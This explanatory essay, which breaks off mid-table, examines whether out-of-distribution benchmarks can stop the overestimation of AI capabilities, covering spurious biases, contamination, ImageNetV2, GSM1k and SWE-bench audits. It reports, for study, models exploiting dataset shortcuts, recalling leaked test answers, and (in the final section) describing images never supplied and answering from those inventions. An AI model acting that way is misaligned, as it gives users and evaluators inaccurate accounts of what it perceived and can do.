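# Can out-of-distribution benchmarks stop the overestimation of AI capabilities?

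## The claim and the terms it uses

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. An out-of-distribution benchmark has tasks that differ systematically from the models' training data. Researchers are interested in such benchmarks because they suspect that a model may earn part of its high score on an ordinary benchmark from patterns peculiar to that benchmark's dataset. If so, anyone who treats the score as a measure of ability will overestimate the model.

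In a 2020 workshop paper, Mishra, Arunkumar, Bryan and Baral of Arizona State University proposed a metric called the WOOD Score (for Weighting Out of Distribution). It measures accuracy, but gives a test item more weight the less it resembles the training data. They expected the metric to favour models that generalise, meaning models that apply what they have learned to unfamiliar input, and so to stop the overestimation of what AI systems can do.

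### Benchmarks, training sets and test sets

Suppose a company wants a program that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. Its developers collect 10,000 reviews and label each one. A learning algorithm then adjusts a model on 9,000 of them, the training set, until the model's answers match most of the labels. The developers keep back the other 1,000, the test set, until training is over. The model's accuracy is the share of the test set that it labels correctly. If other teams train on the same 9,000 reviews and test on the same 1,000, a public table called a leaderboard can rank all the models by accuracy.

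Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list the same parts: a learning problem, a dataset split in two, a metric and a leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a benchmark of small grey images of handwritten digits, on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy and which researchers regard as solved. They trace the format to DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA had funded machine translation and vision research that made grand promises, and it needed a way to tell whether the work was making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework, in which every team got the same concrete problem and the same public training data, and DARPA judged the results on data the teams had not seen.

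Developers usually make the split at random. They shuffle the reviews and cut the pile, so that training and test items come from the same source in the same way. Statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed, or IID, with respect to the training set. The arrangement is cheap, and it also has a mathematical justification. What the developers can observe is the model's average error on the test set. For a model $f$ and a test set of $n$ items, the definition that Freiesleben and Zezulka give amounts to

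$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a review, $y_i$ its correct label and $\ell$ a penalty. In the simplest case the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and accuracy is then $1 - \hat{R}(f)$. What the developers want to know is the expected error,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\left[\ell\left(f(X), Y\right)\right]$$

which is the average over all the reviews that the same source could ever supply. The observed error is a sound estimate of the expected error under three conditions. The test data must be independent of the models, so nobody may train on them. The items must be independent draws from a single distribution. And there must be enough of them: a model with a true accuracy of 90% will typically land within about one percentage point of that figure on 1,000 reviews, but only within about three on 100. When all of this holds,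 test accuracy is a good forecast of accuracy on further reviews from that source.

Suppose the classifier has learned to treat the word "not" as the mark of a bad review. The example comes from *How Robust are Model Rankings* (Mishra and Arunkumar, 2021), a follow-up to the workshop paper. The rule works on "not funny" and "not worth the ticket" but fails on "not bad". To use invented numbers, say 500 of the 1,000 test reviews contain "not" and 450 of those are unfavourable, while 450 of the 500 without it are favourable. A classifier that uses only this word scores 90%. The figure is accurate, because the classifier would score about 90% again on another 1,000 reviews from the same source. But on 1,000 reviews from a magazine whose critics like understatement, where half of the reviews containing "not" are praise, it would get 250 of those right and 450 of the rest, or 70%.

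Mishra and Arunkumar call this kind of unintended correlation between input and output a spurious bias. Here the term means a pattern that predicts the right answer in a dataset but has nothing to do with the task. A shortcut is a rule a model has learned that relies on such a pattern. A dataset such as the reviews can contain a spurious bias without every model trained on it learning the shortcut.

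*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains why an ordinary test cannot expose a shortcut. Many different rules fit the same training data, and several of them will also pass an IID test, because a random split carries the patterns in the training data into the test data. The paper demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned positions rather than shapes. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have passed the IID test. Finding out which one a network uses requires images on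 which the three rules give different answers.

A test is out of distribution (OOD) if its items differ systematically from the training data. For example, Mishra and Arunkumar trained their models on SST-2, a collection of short film reviews by experts, and used IMDb, a collection of full-length reviews by ordinary viewers, as the OOD test. How much the items must differ, and in what respect, is harder to say, but this working definition is enough to state the argument.

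### Where the claim comes from

When Mishra and his co-authors wrote their paper, models had passed the published human scores on several well-known benchmarks. They started from the fact that the same models did markedly worse on OOD data. The follow-up paper names three of those benchmarks: ImageNet, SNLI and SQuAD.

In ImageNet, a model has to choose the right label for a photograph from 1,000 options. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported that a combination of six networks left the correct label out of its five best guesses for 4.94% of the test images, against 5.1% for a human annotator. In SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Estimated human accuracy was 87.7%, and *DR-BiLSTM* (2018) lists several models above that, the best at 89.6%. SQuAD consists of questions about short Wikipedia passages, and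 answers are scored by F1, which measures their overlap with the correct answer. A version of the language model introduced in *BERT* (2018) scored 91.8, against 91.2 for people. By then a harder version of SQuAD, which includes unanswerable questions, was already in use. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), models passed the human score on that version in ten months, compared with 25 months for the original.

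The human scores are also open to some doubt. The ImageNet figure comes from one annotator and a random subset of 1,500 images, and *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* itself warns that the result does not make machine vision better than human vision in general. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined the human baselines of popular language benchmarks and found many of them unreliable. The people who set the first SQuAD baseline were advised to finish five questions in two minutes, at nine dollars an hour, and the scoring method probably made them look worse than they were. Declerck and colleagues also point out an asymmetry that bears directly on the argument of 2020. A model can use spurious correlations between the training items and the test items to give the expected answer without clear evidence for it, while a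 person taking the test has no access to those correlations. In the film-review example, a human reader doesn't know that "not" usually goes with a bad review in this collection, and so can't use that pattern to answer.

Other papers made the same complaint, some earlier and some at the same time. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019) objected that the usual way of building and testing models "overestimates our success at having solved the general task", and called for an evaluation that rewards adapting to new tasks from little experience. *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020) argued that tests drawn from the same distribution as the training data favour models that excel at capturing arbitrary statistical patterns. It asked for a parallel system of evaluation, with its own leaderboard if necessary, that would reward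 generalising as people do. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) repeats the complaint for SNLI and similar collections, saying that models trained on them generally match people on held-out items from the same collection but fall behind on other kinds of inference. However, the OOD result it cites for this is from 2019 and concerns BERT. The Arizona State proposal was more modest, at least in practical terms, because it asked only for a different way of adding up the answers, not a new style of test.

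### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Models earn part of their benchmark scores from spurious biases.
2. An ordinary IID test rewards those biases, so its score overstates what the models can do.
3. Test items unlike the training data do not reward them.
4. A headline score that gives such items more weight forces developers to build models that generalise.

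Therefore, once researchers adopt such a score, the overestimation of AI systems' capabilities stops.

Premise 1 requires that the models have learned a bias in the dataset and that this bias has led them to correct answers they would otherwise have missed. The correlation between "not" and bad reviews can be real without raising a classifier's score, because a classifier that correctly interprets "not funny" will also label it unfavourable. Premise 1 is therefore the counterfactual claim that accuracy would fall if the pattern were removed and the task stayed the same.

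The first half of premise 2 follows almost automatically from the random split, which puts the same pattern into both portions of the data. The second half depends on what people take the score to mean. If the company only wants to sort more reviews from the source that supplied the first 10,000, it will get 90% and the score overstates nothing. The score becomes an overstatement when someone reads it as a measure of the ability to judge the sentiment of film reviews from any source. So the premise requires that the bias weakens or disappears where people want to use the model, and that they read the score in this wider sense.

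Premise 3 holds only if the bias tends to break down as items get further from the training data. Reviews can differ from the training set in length, subject or dialect while "not" still predicts a bad review just as well, and the shortcut will keep earning points on them. Conversely, "The film was not bad" differs by one word from "The film was not good", so a measure of similarity might put the two close together although the shortcut gets only one of them right. The unfamiliar items must also be fair examples of the same task, with correct labels, or a low score on them may reflect bad questions. They must not introduce a bias of their own, a danger that Mishra and Arunkumar acknowledge for separate OOD datasets. Measuring the distance also requires access to the training data.

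Premise 4 is about the pressure that a metric puts on the people who build models. In the 1,000 test reviews, there are 100 on which the "not" rule fails. If each of these has a weight of 3 and the rest have a weight of 1, the total weight is 1,200, and the one-word classifier, which gets only the other 900 right, drops from 90% to 75%. Suppose a rival classifier handles phrases properly but makes more mistakes elsewhere, getting all 100 of the difficult reviews right and 780 of the other 900. It loses by plain accuracy, 88% to 90%, but wins by weighted accuracy, with 1,080 out of 1,200, or 90% to 75%. A team that wants to lead the leaderboard therefore has a reason to build the rival. The example is contrived, because the extra weight falls on exactly the reviews where the shortcut fails. A real metric gives more weight to examples that are less like the training data, and premise 3 addresses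 whether that has the same effect.

Premise 4 also requires developers to care about the weighted score. There is precedent for this in machine learning, where, as Freiesleben and Zezulka observe, researchers largely have to justify a new method by beating the best existing score on a relevant benchmark. But the weighted score would have to become the one that researchers quote, and developers would need to know how to build models that generalise better. Most importantly, generalising has to be the easiest way to get a high weighted score. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) lists gaming among the standard complaints about benchmarks, and cites Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. OOD tests can be gamed too. Premise 4 requires developers to avoid two ways of doing so that Teney et al. (2020)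 describe in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*: exploiting knowledge of how the test was built, and choosing between versions of a model by their scores on the test itself.

The conclusion could come true in two ways. Reweighting lowers the score of a model that relies on shortcuts as soon as anyone computes it, so leaderboard readers are immediately less impressed. The incentive, if it works, also leads to better models, but more slowly. Either might reduce the overestimation without ending it, whereas "stops" is a stronger claim that requires spurious biases to be all or nearly all of the problem. If the human score used for comparison comes from hurried and badly paid annotators, for example, the comparison will make the model look too good under any system of weights.

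## What it means to overestimate a model

According to the 2020 argument, out-of-distribution benchmarks would stop the overestimation of AI systems, but there are three ways to overestimate a model. Score inflation occurs when a model's test score is higher than the score it would get on new items for the same task. A ranking error occurs when the order of a leaderboard would change if the models were tested on new items for the same task. An overclaim is a conclusion about a model's ability that its test score does not support. In the invented figures below, a company tests two film-review classifiers, A and B, and each error occurs without the other two.

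| Error | Published test | New reviews | The company's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score inflation | A 90%, B 85% | A 80%, B 75% | A is the better classifier |
| Ranking error | A 90%, B 88% | A 90%, B 92% | A gets about 90% of such reviews right |
| Overclaim | A 90%, B 85% | A 90%, B 85% | A understands reviews as well as a critic does |

With score inflation, both classifiers lose ten points and their order stays the same. Anyone who planned for the published error rate of 10% would face twice as many mistakes, but the company asked only which classifier was better and got the right answer. With the ranking error, B's published score is too low, perhaps because the test has wrong labels on some reviews that B handled correctly, and neither score is too high. With the overclaim, the test predicts both results perfectly, and the only mistake is in the company's sentence about critics.

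No choice of test items can prevent an overclaim. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare ImageNet, when people present it as a measure of visual understanding in general, to a museum in a Sesame Street story that claims to show everything in the world. They argue that any dataset is specific, finite and tied to a context, though they don't deny that such benchmarks are useful. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, gives the example of the World Economic Forum, which inferred that language models had overtaken people at various cognitive tasks because they had done so on benchmarks for those tasks. An OOD test samples a task more widely than an IID test does, but it still covers only part of the task.

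### Why scores come out too high

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. The developers of the film-review classifier can avoid it by keeping their training and test reviews separate, but large language models are trained on web text that includes many benchmarks and their answers, so test items can get in by accident. A model can also score higher without memorising any answers, by learning the form and structure of the questions from a benchmark's example problems. Fodor cites an estimate that this raised the GPT-3 series' scores on older benchmarks by about 20 percentage points relative to newer ones. He also cites SciEval, a science benchmark that generates some new questions. GPT-4 got 65% of the public physics questions right and 26% of the newly generated ones. He takes this as a sign of how extensive contamination is, although the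 comparison is only valid if the two sets of questions are equally hard.

Repeated tuning against one test set inflates scores even if nobody trains on the test data. Suppose a team builds 100 versions of the review classifier, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tries them all on the same 1,000 reviews. If their errors are independent, the luckiest version will score about 92%, and the team will publish that one. The choice of model now depends on the test data, which breaks one of the conditions for test accuracy to be a sound estimate.

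A shift between the test and its use can cause overestimation even when evaluators are careful, as with the one-word classifier that scored 90% on its own test and 70% on the magazine with understated critics. The WOOD Score addresses this cause. In principle it would also help with contamination, because a test item with a copy in the training data is as similar to that data as possible and would get the least weight. But someone would have to compare the test with the training data, and Hardt points out that evaluators don't know what that data was for models trained on the web. The metric doesn't protect against repeated tuning, since a team can tune to a weighted score as easily as to an unweighted one.

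### ImageNet, built a second time

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to find out how much of the success on two image benchmarks was due to tuning. Developers had been competing on the same test images for almost ten years. The researchers built new test sets by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, and then split the rise in a model's error into three parts. If $S$ is the old test set, $S'$ the new one, and $D$ and $D'$ are the distributions they come from, then

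$$\hat{R}_{S'} - \hat{R}_{S} = \underbrace{(R_{D} - \hat{R}_{S})}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(R_{D'} - R_{D})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(\hat{R}_{S'} - R_{D'})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

where $\hat{R}$ and $R$ are again the observed and the expected error. The adaptivity term is the amount by which tuning to the old test flattered the model. The distribution term is the amount by which the new source is harder for it. The sampling term is luck, and with 10,000 images it is unlikely to exceed one percentage point.

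For ImageNet, the researchers returned to Flickr, the photo-sharing site, and took images uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Crowd workers picked the images that showed a given object from grids of 48, following instructions derived from the original ones. The researchers mixed in some original ImageNet images to see how often workers selected them, then chose new images with similar selection rates. The new set, ImageNetV2, has ten images for each of the 1,000 classes. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes, they drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the original images came from.

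Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With five guesses allowed, its accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. But the ranking hardly changed. The original leader dropped to third and the fourth model rose to first, but both scored 72.2%, so the swap means little. AlexNet, an early deep network, ranked 64th on both lists.

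Later models lost less accuracy on the new test than earlier ones did. New accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with old accuracy, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. If tuning had caused the fall, later models should have lost more, because they came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to the distribution, though they acknowledge that they could not detect tuning that had inflated every model's score equally.

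They also showed that small changes in image selection can shift a distribution. They assembled two easier test sets from the same pool of candidates. With only images that at least 70% of the workers had selected, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. With the ten most-selected images in each class, accuracy rose 2.1 points above the original. All three sets had correct labels, yet average accuracy on them differed by about 14 points. Both the 72% and the 83% figures depend on selection details that the leaderboard doesn't show, so it is hard to say that the first was the true accuracy and the second an inflated one.

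In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar et al. (2020) found that people were equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while every model was less accurate on ImageNetV2. They concluded that directly comparing human and machine accuracy may overstate how well the machines perform. So a benchmark can rank models correctly and still lead readers to overestimate them relative to people.

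### New problems in school arithmetic

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, ran a similar experiment on language models, this time with contamination as the main suspect. The benchmark was GSM8k, a public collection of about 8,500 word problems that require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By June 2024 the top models were scoring over 95%. Annotators wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. (The later GSM-Symbolic, by contrast, alters existing GSM8k problems.)

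The researchers gave several kinds of evidence that the new problems were no harder. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models too old to have seen GSM8k did about equally well on both sets, although GPT-2's result is weak evidence because its largest version solved less than 1% of either.

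The largest fall in the final version of the paper is eight percentage points. The table gives some of Zhang and colleagues' results in percent, with the change in percentage points under the standard prompt and an alternative one.

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Change | Change with alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 | −7.4 |
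| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | −4.4 | +0.5 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k) | 78.8 | 74.8 | −4.0 | −0.7 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0 | 75.5 | −3.5 | −1.9 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 | +0.6 |

Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral lost points at almost every size, while the strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues report that the same families' scores still looked inflated with the alternative prompt, which used worked examples from outside GSM8k and a slightly different answer format. The pattern is less consistent for individual models. With the alternative prompt, the two Phi-3 models' drops in the table nearly or entirely disappeared, though the older Phi-1.5 lost about five points with either prompt.

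Unlike the falls on ImageNetV2, these were uneven, and uneven falls can disturb a ranking. Math-Shepherd, a version of a Mistral model trained for mathematics, led Claude 3 Opus by 2.4 points on the old problems and trailed it by 7 on the new ones. (With the alternative prompt it trailed on both.)

To see whether leaked test items explained the falls, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test, on the theory that a model assigns a higher probability to text it has seen in training. Scores did tend to fall further for models that assigned the text a higher probability, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd's score fell by seven points even though it assigned the text a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models' scores barely fell even though they assigned it a high one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may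 also have collected training data that resembled the benchmark, or chosen the final version of a model by its benchmark score, which is a form of tuning. They also argue that models with inflated scores can still reason, and Math-Shepherd did solve three quarters of the unpublished problems.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of inflation. It seems unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from contamination, so the researchers lean towards the view that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has seen the test. If so, inflation on an easy benchmark would mostly affect weaker models. But GSM1k can't show whether this holds for the models of 2025 and 2026, because its creators promised to publish the problems by June 2025, and a high score on a published set could again reflect contamination.

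### Rankings and scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that the ranking of models is the part of a benchmark result worth trusting. He accepts the standard complaints about benchmarks, including that models exploit artefacts in the data, but asks why benchmarks worked anyway. Statisticians would have locked the test sets away, whereas machine learning researchers put them on the internet and competed over them for years, and image classifiers still improved. His explanation is that rankings carry over from one dataset to another surprisingly well, while accuracies don't, even between similar datasets. Models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and their ImageNet ranking agrees with their ranking on many other datasets.

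In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) assembled a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible, and trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it. The designs ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet, and their improvements over earlier designs were strongly correlated across the two datasets.

This result is impressive but narrow, because the networks learned from ImageNot's own training images before they took its test. The experiment therefore compared ways of building a model. It did not test finished models, which might have learned shortcuts from ImageNet, on unfamiliar pictures. ImageNetV2 did test finished models, but on pictures chosen to be as familiar as possible. The WOOD Score concerns finished models on unfamiliar data, which neither experiment covers. If the ranking held in that case too, a weighted score would lower every model's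 number without giving any team a new reason to build a different kind of model.

Hardt does not extend his confidence to language models. Evaluators can't control what a model was trained on, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. He proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before testing, so that all of them are equally well prepared.

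He also distrusts leaderboards that combine many tasks into one ranking. Results from voting theory imply that the more diverse the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking is to irrelevant changes, such as the arrival of weak competitors. For example, a leaderboard might rank models by their average place over three tasks. Model P beats model Q on two tasks and Q beats P on the third, so P leads with an average place of 1.33 to Q's 1.67. Then two weak models enter. They come last on the first two tasks but land between Q and P on the third. P's average place is now 2 and Q's is still 1.67, so Q leads, although neither model's answers have changed.

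His last worry is that models are becoming better than the people who mark their answers. Other models can do the marking, but they give higher marks to models similar to themselves. When the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

More recent measurements also give reason for caution about rankings. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the research organisation Epoch AI varied the scaffold, the software that controls an AI agent and supplies its tools, on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. If two companies use different scaffolds, their models can therefore be ranked in the wrong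 order even when the test items are sound. Chance can also produce a wrong ranking, yet *Measuring what matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons.

### Underestimating a model

The opposite of an overclaim is also common, at least in research papers. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) calls it "underclaiming" when scholarly claims imply that the best current systems are much less capable than they are. His main example is a 2017 result from Jia and Liang, who added distracting sentences to the passages in SQuAD, a reading test, and left the questions unchanged. The additions fooled many models but not people. On the harder of their two versions, the best model they studied fell from an F1 score of 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 on the original test and 69 on that version, but later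 papers still cited the 2017 result as if it described current systems. One of them, *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, made much the same complaint as the Arizona State group in the same year, based partly on this outdated result.

Such delays are hard to avoid because analysing a model takes time. Bowman sampled ten analysis papers from a 2021 conference and found none that studied a model newer than the summer of 2019. Five studied only BERT, which scored slightly below chance on one test of common sense where its successor DeBERTa scored 96%.

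He also objects to adversarial collection, in which people write questions until they find some that a particular model gets wrong, and then use those as the test. Any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a collection of its own mistakes, and similar models will do badly too, whatever their ability. The absolute score on such a test therefore doesn't measure capability. Similarly, if a benchmark gives items more weight because models tend to fail them, a low total is partly a result of the weights.

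Some researchers may stress a system's limits in the hope of discouraging harmful uses. Bowman expects this to backfire, because an operator who can see that a system works will stop listening to researchers who say it doesn't, even when they correctly warn that it is biased. He also worries that a field that underrates its own systems will fail to prepare for their effects.

A faulty test can underestimate a model even when its results are reported accurately. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from public software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and it passes if the new code survives tests that the model can't see. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated why it wasn't rising faster. At least six engineers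 reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Many of the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with, which are the ones most likely to be faulty. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score 84%, only three points above the best model.

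But OpenAI also found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a parameter, recalled from the software's release notes, that the hidden tests required but the problem description omitted. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over as many as 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement, and in one case Gemini needed little more than the task's reference number. This shows that models from three developers were contaminated, but not how many points contamination added to their scores. Scores on this benchmark can therefore be too low because of faulty tests or too high because of contamination, depending on whether the model has seen the answers.

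OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the same questioning had revealed fewer and milder cases of contamination. Frontier models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

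## Whether models exploit patterns peculiar to their datasets

The argument of 2020 begins with the claim that models earn part of their benchmark scores from spurious biases. A pattern isn't spurious just because it is simple, and "not" really does turn praise into criticism much of the time. What matters is what happens when someone edits the item. Let $z(x)$ be a feature of an item $x$, such as the presence of "not", and let $y(x)$ be the right answer. Suppose the feature predicts the answer in some dataset. The pattern is spurious if an edit can turn $x$ into $x'$ so that

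$$z(x') \neq z(x) \quad \text{but} \quad y(x') = y(x)$$

and the pattern then points to the wrong answer. A model $f$ has learned the shortcut if its answer follows the feature on such pairs, so that $f(x') \neq f(x)$. For example, "not funny" and "unfunny" mean the same, but the one-word classifier labels the first unfavourable and the second favourable. The reverse edit also works: "not bad" keeps the word while the right answer changes.

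The same word can carry both a useful regularity and a spurious bias. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, many entailed sentences contain the word "animal" because people wrote it where the first sentence had "dog". A model that learns that dogs are animals can use this knowledge anywhere, but one that learns to treat "animal" as a sign of entailment will wrongly predict entailment when the first sentence is about a child and the second is about an animal. The example comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), one of the papers that made such patterns a central concern in language research.

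### Hiding part of the item

Researchers usually look for spurious biases with a partial-input test, which *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) breaks into four steps. The researcher chooses a part of the input that should not be enough to answer, removes the rest from every training and test item, trains a model from scratch on what remains, and tests it. The researcher then compares the model's score with a baseline, usually the score for always giving the most common answer.

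For SNLI, the natural test is to give a model only the second sentence of each pair, called the hypothesis. Nobody can tell whether "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" contradicts another sentence without reading that other sentence. Yet Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only their words and word pairs, and it got 67.0% of the SNLI test right. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied sources, the classifier scored 52% to 54%, against a baseline of 35%.

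In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested on ten such datasets a neural network that read only the hypothesis. It reached 69.0% on SNLI, and on six of the ten it did better than always giving the most common answer. On one of those six it scored 86.6%, while the best published system, which read both sentences, scored 80.6%. On the other four datasets, the network learned only to give the most common answer.

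The patterns in SNLI came from the way crowd workers wrote it. They read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). Their shortcuts made "nobody" and "no" signs of contradiction. "Sleeping" became another because it contradicts almost any activity, as did "cat", probably because so many captions were about dogs. Neutral sentences tended to be longer, because workers added a reason or purpose that the caption didn't mention. "Animals" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment because the instructions used both words in their example of an entailed sentence.

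Language models, like hurried people, can introduce such patterns. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tested second sentences written by language models. It found that a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's second sentences got 72% right on SNLI and 88% right on GPT-4's sentences.

Gururangan and colleagues also divided the SNLI test set into easy items, which their classifier had labeled correctly without seeing the first sentence, and hard items, which it had mislabeled. The best of three leading models scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that the field had overestimated its success. But their classifier got all the hard items wrong, so a model that gets nearly three quarters of them right has learned a good deal that the classifier hasn't. The hard items may also be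 harder for reasons unrelated to spurious biases.

A partial-input test can't detect a shortcut that depends on comparing the two sentences. In SNLI, 8.8% of the entailed sentences use only words from the first sentence, compared with 0.2% of the others, so a model may learn that shared words mean entailment. But "The judge saw the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer saw the judge". McCoy and colleagues (2019) built a test called HANS from pairs on which this kind of rule fails. After training on MultiNLI, BERT did well on MultiNLI's own test but got most of these pairs wrong. BERT was given both sentences in each pair, so its errors on HANS are direct evidence of a shortcut.

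### Choosing an answer without the question

Many tests of language models are multiple-choice, and hiding the questions can show whether a model finds the right answers through patterns in the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, it scored 41%, where guessing gives 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong options written by language models are easier to tell from the right answer. The model scored 34% on SuperGPQA, another test built with the help of language models, where guessing also gives 10%.

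These scores measure what a model could learn from the datasets, which may be much more than models normally exploit. Without the fine-tuning, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given the answer options without the question.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, did no fine-tuning in their main experiment. They gave 12 models the answer options without the questions and told them to use any strategy necessary. All 12 did well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a school science test where guessing gives about 25% because most questions have four options. The researchers then read the reasoning written by three of the models. Some of it was shallow, as when one model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves or tried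 to infer the missing question. When a model inferred a question on ARC and then answered correctly, the inferred question matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly.

Balepur and colleagues therefore reject the usual view that answering correctly without seeing the question is always a flaw. Ruling out "spiders eat grass" takes some knowledge of biology, which the test is meant to measure. This is a good objection to reading 55.7% as the share of GPT-5's score that comes from spurious biases. But a person who can only eliminate bad options would do worse on questions without options, and the same may be true of a model.

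A model might also know the missing question because it saw the test in training. The researchers couldn't rule this out, although none of the guesses repeated a question word for word. *From Small to Large* (2026) asked twelve current models to reconstruct medical questions from their four answer options, and the strongest recovered about 25%. The models that did this best also had the highest ordinary scores. Seeing the test in training would explain that, but so would knowing more medicine. Some questions may also be easy both to answer and to reconstruct. In the same paper, small models trailed their larger counterparts by 10.1 points when given the answer options and by 13.4 without them, so multiple choice makes small models look closer to the best than they are.

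### Answering without the image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions from several visual benchmarks without supplying the images or mentioning that they were missing. The models often described the missing images in detail and based their answers on those descriptions. The table gives their accuracy in percent, first without the images and then with them, calculated from the paper's counts where necessary.

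| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20 | 43.8 / 61.5 | 44.9 / 63.5 | 32.1 / 68.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20 | 43.9 / 65.5 | 49.2 / 65.9 | 37.9 / 77.8 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25 | 47.9 / 76.0 | 49.6 / 68.0 | 44.6 / 81.0 |

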